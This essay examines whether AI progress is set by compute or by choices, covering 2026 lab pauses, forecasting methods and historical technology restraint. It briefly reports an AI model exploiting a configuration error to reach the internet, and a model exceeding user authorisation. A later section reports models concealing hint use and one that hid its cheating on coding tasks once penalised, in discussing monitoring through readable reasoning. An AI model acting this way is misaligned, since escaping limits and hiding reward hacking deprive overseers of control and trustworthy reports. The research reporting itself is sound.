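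On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown worth "an extra year or two". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eight days later, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models because one of them had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Meanwhile, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised.

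Anthropic's longest delay came earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model.

| Company | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
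| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The next Astra model after GPT-6 | From a planned October release to 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |

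These delays are small compared with the growth of compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the yearly growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold, so nobody could detect a six-week pause in the long-run trend. Laboratories can evidently stop training when they want to, but they haven't stopped long enough to show what a serious halt would do.

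A delay in training can also set a laboratory back by less than the length of the delay, because companies keep receiving chips in the meantime. The computing power that Broadcom shipped in Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a laboratory's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have about 11% more after waiting six weeks. A run that would have taken six months on the chips it had in November would then take about two and a half weeks less. This assumes that the laboratory could not have added the new chips partway through the run.

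Anthropic's pause was partial as well. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, though Amodei expected it to make up only some of the delay. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and planned to move more than a hundred other employees. These moves might slow the company more than the six weeks, especially if good researchers are harder to replace than chips.

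Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the run, so outsiders cannot check that the company moved it. The critic still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He also points out that the company released its commercial models as usual. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the shares began trading.

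The people making these decisions say that competition limits them. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers included Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. If the chief scientist of a leading laboratory doesn't feel free to slow down, that is some support for the view that laboratories have little control over the pace.

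It isn't conclusive, because these people also want the government to act, which gives them a reason to stress what they can't do themselves. Governments have done little so far. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large laboratories can afford to follow but start-ups cannot.

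### Whether rivals filled the gap

OpenAI's customers had plenty of alternatives while it withheld its next Astra model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 from Anthropic on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba on 16 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November.

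Progress at the frontier showed no sign of slowing that autumn. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index with 166 points, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 164. By late November the record was 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index, and Parekh put OpenAI and Anthropic level at that score. The record had risen eight points in eleven weeks, compared with about three at the usual rate since September 2024 of 14 points a year.

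The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI refits the scale as it adds tests and models, and two dates are too few to show a trend. OpenAI's pause also didn't necessarily cause its rivals to speed up. Companies plan large models many months ahead, so Google and Anthropic would probably have released theirs anyway. Anthropic's pause in pretraining can't have affected any of the November models, and any effects should appear in 2027.

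The events of that autumn show that no single laboratory's release schedule determined how good the best available model was. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra while it withheld the update, and anyone who wanted a newer model could buy one from Google or Anthropic. It is much harder to tell from the rivals' release dates how much OpenAI's research matters to them.

### How fast followers catch up

Leads in AI are short. By one count, the top position on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Globaia counts only changes from one laboratory to another and finds 12 between March 2023 and late 2026, about one every four months. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months on the general index and by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

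*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives similar figures. He writes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is why he considers six weeks a substantial delay.

If followers worked independently, these gaps would limit how long any one laboratory's halt could delay the frontier. If the leader were three months ahead, a six-week halt would delay the frontier by six weeks, because no rival would catch up in that time. A two-year halt would delay it by only three months, because the next laboratory would then take over.

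But followers learn from leaders, so the gap we observe is smaller than it would be if they worked alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares followers to cyclists who ride behind another rider to save effort. They can train on the leader's outputs, copy methods the leader has shown to work, and buy the same training data a few months later for much less. The article estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American laboratories.

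The larger figure starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The effective-compute figures from 80,000 Hours give almost the same result. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 16-fold disadvantage takes ln(16) / ln(12) ≈ 1.1 years to make up, or a little over 13 months. Chinese models trail by only about half that, and the think tank attributes the difference to distillation.

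Both calculations turn compute into time in much the same way, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Chinese laboratories might also have caught up through better methods of their own. ChinaTalk doubts this because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, but it grants that evidence on distillation is scarce. It mentions a possible test. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If that is true and copying matters as much as the estimate implies, the gap should widen.

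Because Chinese laboratories depend on American models, a halt by every American laboratory would delay the field by about twice the observed gap between the two countries. If the halt began today, Chinese laboratories could still learn from the existing American models and might match them in six or seven months. With nobody left to follow, they would then progress more slowly for a while, until the frontier was 13 to 14 months behind where it would have been.

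The same reasoning applies within the United States, but nobody has estimated how far OpenAI would trail Anthropic, or the reverse, if neither could see the other's products, hire its staff or read its papers. A halt by one laboratory would barely slow the field only if its rivals would have made the same progress without it, and frequent changes of lead can't establish that.

The difference also matters for Amodei's "extra year or two". Suppose American laboratories halved their pace for two years, which would leave them one year behind their old trend. If Chinese laboratories started six and a half months behind and kept their usual pace, they would finish about five and a half months ahead. But if they could not keep that pace without American progress to copy, and settled 13 and a half months behind the old American trend, they would finish about six weeks behind the American laboratories.

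This is roughly why ChinaTalk thinks the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than many people assume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making advanced AI safe would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than any American lead, and therefore an agreement with China.

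## How well have forecasts from compute done?

If capability follows compute, we should be able to forecast AI by extrapolating computing power, without knowing which laboratory will lead or what anyone will invent. Forecasters have tried this since the 1970s, so we can check some of their predictions. They had to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need and how fast compute would grow. Later forecasters also estimated how fast methods would improve.

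### Moravec and the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because engineers had written programs that did roughly the same job as the retina. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each indicating an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

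Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction.

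Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030. In another article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

Moravec's hardware forecast looks about right. Each of the two gaming cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 could perform about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If compute per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, a card at the same price would reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s around 2028. This comparison makes his forecast look somewhat better than it was, because graphics cards reach such speeds only on suitable calculations. Moravec noted a similar limit in Deep Blue, which he said was thousands of times slower at anything other than chess.

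He was wrong about who would pay. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. He did expect manufacturers to train robots on central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, and then copy the results. Such a computer, running at 10¹⁷ operations per second, could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks, but Grok 4 would have taken about 160 years.

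Moravec's own history of his forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), shows how much they had changed before 1998.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | After about ten years of effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
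| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the compute required rose a hundredfold as he revised his reasoning. By 2004 several supercomputers exceeded the mid-1980s figure, but robotics researchers could not use them. The first two forecasts depended on someone funding the work, and nobody did.

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. He thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, or, as he joked, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The evidence so far favors Moravec on hardware, since nobody has built anything like modern AI on a 1970s computer. But just one of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet exceeded his 1974 estimate for the whole brain, even though AlexNet could only label pictures.

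### Cotra's calculation

By 2020 forecasters could use the compute of actual training runs. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of that year, which Scott Alexander re-examined in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Nobody knew, so she weighted several guesses based on biology. One was the total computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. For others, she started from the computing power of a human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn, from seconds to years, because longer tasks take more compute to learn.

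She then estimated how much compute developers could afford, based on the falling price of computation and growth in company spending. Her forecast date was when this compute, adjusted upward because better algorithms would need less of it, would reach the requirement. With constant growth, the wait in years is ln(R/A) / ln(g), the same formula as for the delay from a missing invention. R is the effective compute required, A is the amount in the largest training run today, and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Alexander describes the gap in 2020 as about twelve factors of ten, so ln(R/A) is about 27.6.

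Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox, whose 2025 review is the source of Alexander's comparison, used Epoch AI's measurements and found that it grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer, and they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the measured figure was about 200%.

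The formula shows how much each error mattered. The forecasters expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year and an algorithmic gain of 1.3-fold, which implies that they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 ÷ 1.3).

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's: algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
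| Algorithms improve threefold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Algorithms improve threefold, and physical compute grows as measured | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the algorithm figure removes nine of the ten excess years. The constant rates are a simplification, since spending can't grow faster than the economy for decades. Cotra's own median date was later, in 2053.

Her figure came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which implied a 1.7-fold gain each year. She lowered it because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards an AI that transforms the economy. She also warned, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." But as the table shows, the unadjusted figure would have shortened the timeline by only about four years.

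Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for using a single number, rather than a range, for the rate of algorithmic progress. This made the model overconfident, so it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Some readers of Alexander's review suspect that if the algorithm figure had produced a startling date, Cotra would have found reasons to change another input. Nobody can rule this out, but Alexander thinks it's unlikely because Cotra had very few studies to choose from.

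### What Crox changed

Alexander writes that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when given Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes, and only one was to the growth rates.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date when AI could do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

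Crox then accounted for slower growth as budgets reached their limits, and got an average of 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

Crox lowered the requirement because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes about a million times as much effective compute. Starting from the 2024 systems, Crox therefore estimated a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP at 2022 levels of efficiency, 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10³⁶. The 2.5% may be reasonable, but he called it hard to ground in evidence. So about half of the move to 2030 comes from a judgement about what AI could already do, which can't be derived from measurements of compute.

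Crox's figures also suggest that the compute inputs were less accurate than Alexander says. In the version of Davidson's model that Crox started from, physical compute for training grew only about twofold a year, whereas Epoch AI measured four- to fivefold growth. Small errors in spending and prices become large when they are multiplied together every year. Crox expected the data centres that train the leading models of 2027 to cost around $10 billion, but soon conceded that this was probably too low.

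Cotra's compute inputs therefore held up well and Davidson's only moderately, while both badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Defenders of the compute-driven view can point out that Cotra foresaw the data-centre boom without knowing which companies would lead it. They can also argue that compute produced some of the algorithmic progress the forecasts missed, because gains like the transformer's grow with scale, which the AlexNet study couldn't detect. A contingency theorist can answer that the forecasts failed on the input describing what people would discover. Both points are fair, but the error doesn't show that particular people mattered, since the rate of progress can be hard to predict even if every inventor is replaceable.

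Alexander scores the forecast against a threefold figure that is uncertain. If Whitfill's objection were right and the compute needed halved only every six years, crossing twelve factors of ten at the measured growth of compute would take about 20 years. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain over all stages of training, it would take about eight years. AGI hasn't arrived, so we can't use its date to decide between these estimates. Alexander judges the corrected date by its agreement with current opinion, which relies partly on the same trends.

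### Where the starting point came from

A forecast of this kind requires an estimate of how good algorithms already are, as well as how fast they improve. Cotra estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who objects that Cotra based this estimate on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argues that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI methods of 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

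Twenty years of algorithmic progress at Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year amount to a factor of about 190, which is not far outside her margin of error, compared with 3.5 billion at threefold a year. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes the starting point matter far more, and that was close to a guess. Alexander found the objection interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

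Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole method was flawed. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky distrusted the biological guesses and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, for example, but it would be odd to describe that change as using the methods of 1900 more efficiently.

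Alexander replies that no such shift had occurred by February 2026. Scaling laws have mostly held, and he counts only two breaks in the history of AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about. Around 2024, when developers taught models to use more compute while answering, the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete began to grow faster. He considers this second break too small to explain Cotra's error on a scale that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

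One critic replied that this second break is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress still sped up, so the relation between training compute and capability that Cotra relied on had changed. Another reader defended her, arguing that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

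The critic also objects to averaging guesses that nobody has reason to trust. If an estimate multiplies five numbers, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But the result is only that close if each number is roughly right to begin with. Alexander observes that Cotra's highest and lowest guesses cancel out, so removing them barely changes the forecast date. This doesn't reassure the critic, because a method that produces absurd extremes may have produced the middle by luck.

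Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed sooner or people would find a new paradigm in the meantime. Alexander credits him with being right so far about deep learning. The claim that people would find a new paradigm resembles the compute-driven premise that somebody will soon find whatever method is needed. That claim hasn't been tested, because deep learning has kept improving.

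Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling current approaches, without discovering a new paradigm. His model therefore can't be used to test whether a new paradigm is needed either.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The first reasoning model, o1, was released that September. The dates don't match exactly, but the best score changes only when a better model comes out, so the month of the break is approximate. The size of the break also depends on which tests the index includes. Developers train reasoning models on tasks whose answers a program can check, so an index with many math and coding questions will show a larger acceleration than one without them.

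Abram, who debates Tsvi in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, explains how a new method can speed up progress when an old one nears its limit. A model that only imitates text can do roughly what the people who wrote it could do. Training on people's ratings of its answers raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Rewarding answers that a program can check raises it again, because nobody needs to have written or judged them. Abram counts two such changes, one with ChatGPT in 2022 and one with reasoning models in 2024, and takes them as a sign that laboratories will find another method when they need it.

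Tsvi asks what justifies that inference. He thinks a very capable mind requires many algorithmic ideas, of which people have found few, and that success at familiar tasks is little evidence about the ideas still missing. Abram replies that researchers can fail and try again as often as they like. That is a good reason to expect a solution eventually, but we can't infer from it how many attempts the next one will take.

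An acceleration caused by a new method counts against the compute-driven view if the view is that compute alone sets the pace, since training compute did not start growing 90% faster in 2024. It counts much less against the claim that inventors are replaceable, since DeepSeek and Moonshot followed OpenAI within months. If reasoning models had come a year later and then brought the same acceleration, the best models would have ended up a little under six months behind, because the old rate would still have produced more than half as much progress in that year.

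The break's effect on forecasts depends on whether it lasts. The tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues cite for reasoning models equals about one year of growth at Epoch AI's rate, so, as Alexander says, a single step of that size would barely change a forecast that spans decades. A permanent 90% increase in the pace would nearly halve the remaining time. The index has kept rising at close to the new rate for about two years, which looks like more than a single step. But developers started with very little reinforcement learning and could increase it quickly. Once reinforcement learning uses most of their training compute, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, and progress may slow again.

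An average over both periods would hide the change. If the index rose 7.5 points a year for two years and then 14 points a year for two more, the average would be just under 11 points a year. Moravec's history of AI computing contains a more extreme case. The power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, then reached 500 million by 1998. Growth averaged 18% a year over the whole period, but power grew almost not at all for thirty years and then doubled every year.

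### Trends that people maintain

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show that nobody could have changed the trend, because people can make a trend regular by making the same decisions every year. Moravec describes something like this in the chip industry, where doubling computer power every two years became the accepted pace. Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat that pace, and those that fell behind lost business. Forecasters who extrapolated the trend were relying on companies to keep trying to beat it.

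For thirty years from 1960, a forecast that next year's AI programs would run at about a million instructions per second would have been right nearly every time. Ordinary computers became 100,000 times more powerful over that period, but AI researchers didn't benefit because funders cut their budgets and more groups shared what was left. Chess programs were an exception, because computer makers lent their fastest machines to run them for the publicity. Any of those companies could have made the forecast wrong by lending a machine to a robotics laboratory.

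## If the timing were fixed, would the outcome be?

If forecasters could correctly predict when advanced AI would arrive and nobody could change the date, developers might still build different kinds of AI, with different effects on people. Barnett and colleagues deny even this, because they think AI is bound to end up replacing workers rather than assisting them.

### The room and the robot

Barnett and colleagues give the example of a room that needs cleaning. One company gives the cleaner a better vacuum, or a robotic arm to pick up rubbish. Another builds a robot that cleans the room alone. The first company's product still requires a person in every room, so the supply of cleaners limits how many rooms get cleaned. A factory can make a thousand of the robots, which can clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think that nearly every job works like this. In their view, AI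 will assist people for as long as it can't do whole jobs, but complete substitutes will win in the long run.

Better tools can postpone full automation by making human work cheaper. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, so each room costs $10 in wages. With a tool that lets the same person clean ten rooms an hour, each room costs $2. A robot that costs $3 a room would be cheaper than the unaided cleaner, but not the cleaner with the tool. Better tools probably can't postpone full automation forever, because the robot's cost can keep falling, while wages can't fall below what a person will accept. If demand grew a hundredfold, there would also be too few cleaners.

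So if machines that do whole jobs are possible, somebody will very likely build them. How widely people will use them is less certain, since customers may prefer a human teacher and the law may require a doctor's signature. Keller, who wants life-saving technology to spread quickly, expects the American Medical Association to fight hard to reserve work for doctors.

The effects on workers are even less settled. In an article that Drago quotes, Matthew Barnett guessed that the chance of wages crashing below subsistence was about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on government payments, investments or charity, since rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. It cites Qatar, which shares its gas wealth with its citizens. Drago replies that many other oil-rich states have treated their people badly. Countries with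 similar resources can have very different governments, so a technology that made labour unnecessary would not determine how people lived.

### What people have held back

Barnett and colleagues accept that people sometimes restrain a technology, but think this is easy only when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. If a technology brings a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, they expect that efforts to prevent it will fail. They concede that governments may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use. This is a large concession, because rules about use can change a technology's effects even if everyone eventually has it.

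The first four cases in the table are theirs. The other two come from AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), which summarises case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

| Technology | What people restrained | For how long | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | New plants in many countries | Since about 1970 | Coal, gas, oil and hydropower |
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread, and their use in war | Spread since the 1960s, use since 1945 | None, though some countries rely on an ally's weapons |
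| Strong encryption | Export, and use without government access | Mostly during the 1990s | None |
| Human cloning | The birth of cloned people | About a generation | Ordinary reproduction and fertility treatment |
| Geoengineering | Deployment and most research | Decades | Cutting emissions, at much greater cost |
| Deliberate infection in covid vaccine trials | Trials before the first approvals | The first year or so of the pandemic | Ordinary trials, which take longer |

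Nuclear power had substitutes, but they weren't nearly as good. AI Impacts estimates that restricting it has sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. Italy still banned it, and American safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the American rules were a mistake but prove that people can impede a technology.

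The price gap is partly a result of the restraint. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of plants built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Earlier governments therefore helped set the price that governments now use to judge whether nuclear power is competitive.

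Nuclear weapons are a better test, as Barnett and colleagues say, because nothing else has comparable power. Nobody prevented them, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Many countries that could build a bomb have not, partly because the United States promised to defend them. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. The weapon may have been inevitable once physicists understood fission, but decisions have greatly affected who owns it and what they do with it.

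Encryption fits the Mechanize argument best. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read messages. According to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Anyone can copy a program or a trained model's parameters for almost nothing, but training a leading model takes large data centres and chips from a few suppliers.

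This difference matters to an older argument. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged it probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he was considering technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants when he explained why a watertight ban would be so difficult. AI Impacts likewise expects the lessons of nuclear power to transfer better if powerful AI needs big facilities that inspectors can track, but warns that inspectors might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

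Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they answer that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. An opinion piece in The Guardian says that nobody has cloned a person although it has been possible for over a decade, and that the only scientist to genetically engineer humans went to prison. Barnett and colleagues' answer still seems right, because a company can't make much money from a clone within a few years. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about AI.

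Geoengineering is harder for them to explain. Cooling the planet, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Yet scientists and activists prevented most research into it for decades. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. If one editor could end the restraint, economic incentives alone did not determine when it would end.

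The main weakness of the comparison is that AI companies can sell what they make, while nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate. The benefits of nuclear power and faster vaccine trials are also spread widely, and a regulator who approves something harmful gets more blame than one who blocks something useful. AI Impacts considers the question of who captures the value to be the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

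There may be many more such cases. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. He has listed about 160 candidates, but many still need analysis, and some may have failed for ordinary technical reasons. Because he was looking for cases of restraint, his list can't show how common restraint is.

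Drago objects that the Mechanize rule is impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up wasn't decisive. A fair test would have to rate each technology's importance before anyone knew whether people would give it up. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, adds that the rule treats humanity's capacity to act together as fixed, though that capacity might improve.

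Timing probably affects restraint more than either side allows. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, because an existing technology gives other countries a design to copy and proof that it works. Language models already exist, so governments that want to restrain them are in a position more like the one they faced with nuclear weapons after 1945 than the one they face with cloning.

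### Different systems from the same compute

Developers also make design choices that don't involve restraint. If compute determined what kind of AI is built as well as when, laboratories with similar amounts of compute should have built similar systems.

In the 2010s, DeepMind and OpenAI spent much of their effort on programs that learned by playing games. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in April 2019. By the company's own figures, training it took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 took a year later. The program could only play Dota, whereas GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions on most subjects.

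AI developers had strong reasons to work on text. The internet supplied it almost free, while a game-playing program needs a simulator that keeps score. Customers will also pay for help with writing and programming. Google released BERT, a language model, within months of OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, so text would probably have attracted attention soon even if OpenAI had assigned all its researchers to games. The choice between text and games could still have affected which kind of AI came first. A model trained on text learns human concepts and can take instructions in words, but a program trained only on a score doesn't need to learn either.

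Readable reasoning is another feature that could have been different. Reasoning models write their intermediate steps in ordinary language, so people can check them. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a network's internal state might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. A model that passed this state from step to step could in principle carry far more information than one that writes words.

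In late 2024, researchers at Meta trained a model to reason without writing out its steps. It beat written reasoning on some logic puzzles but did worse on school mathematics. Written reasoning can also become hard to read during training. When DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, the model mixed languages in its reasoning. For R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek may have accepted the loss because it was small. A company that could gain a large advantage from unreadable reasoning would find the same choice much harder.

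Even reasoning in plain English may not reveal what a model is doing. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In the same year, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. It went on cheating but stopped writing about it. These results suggest that readability depends partly on training decisions, since the researchers could have chosen not to penalise what the model wrote. That summer, about forty researchers from several laboratories warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning, and asked developers to consider this when choosing how to train them.

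Compute has even less influence over whether a company publishes a model's parameters, usually called its weights, because the file is the same either way. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in stages during 2019, then kept GPT-3's private and sold access to the model. DeepSeek released R1's weights for free. Leading companies usually keep their weights private for financial reasons, while followers usually publish theirs because doing so can win users.

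A company can't take published weights back, so one release is enough to keep a strong open model available. Suppose five companies behind the leaders each have an independent 30% chance of publishing one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A strong open model can therefore be very likely even though each company is free not to publish. How good the best open model is, and what safeguards its developer builds in, would still depend on who publishes.

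### Completion without a fixed path

Someone might accept all this and answer that the differences are temporary. On this view, laboratories that trained on games first would get to text later, and an assistant built today is only a step towards its replacement. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a general version of this idea, the "Technological Completion Conjecture". According to the conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops.

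The conjecture would be false if a technology were physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did. Its condition could also fail, for instance if a catastrophe ended research. Bostrom finds the conjecture plausible because a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

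This supports only the mildest claim about AI, that it will arrive eventually. Bostrom says that having a capability doesn't mean using it in a particular way, or at all. For example, Drago notes that Mesoamerican societies put wheels on toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built paved roads, one over sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of animals to pull them, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

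Bostrom also thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear, on institutions and individual choices, and on chance. In his 2002 paper he proposed making use of this through differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs to come before new biological weapons. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, credits that paper with the term but not with the idea, which is older.

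The principle can also favour faster AI, so people who agree that the order in which technologies arrive matters can still disagree about the best order. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with other risks, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

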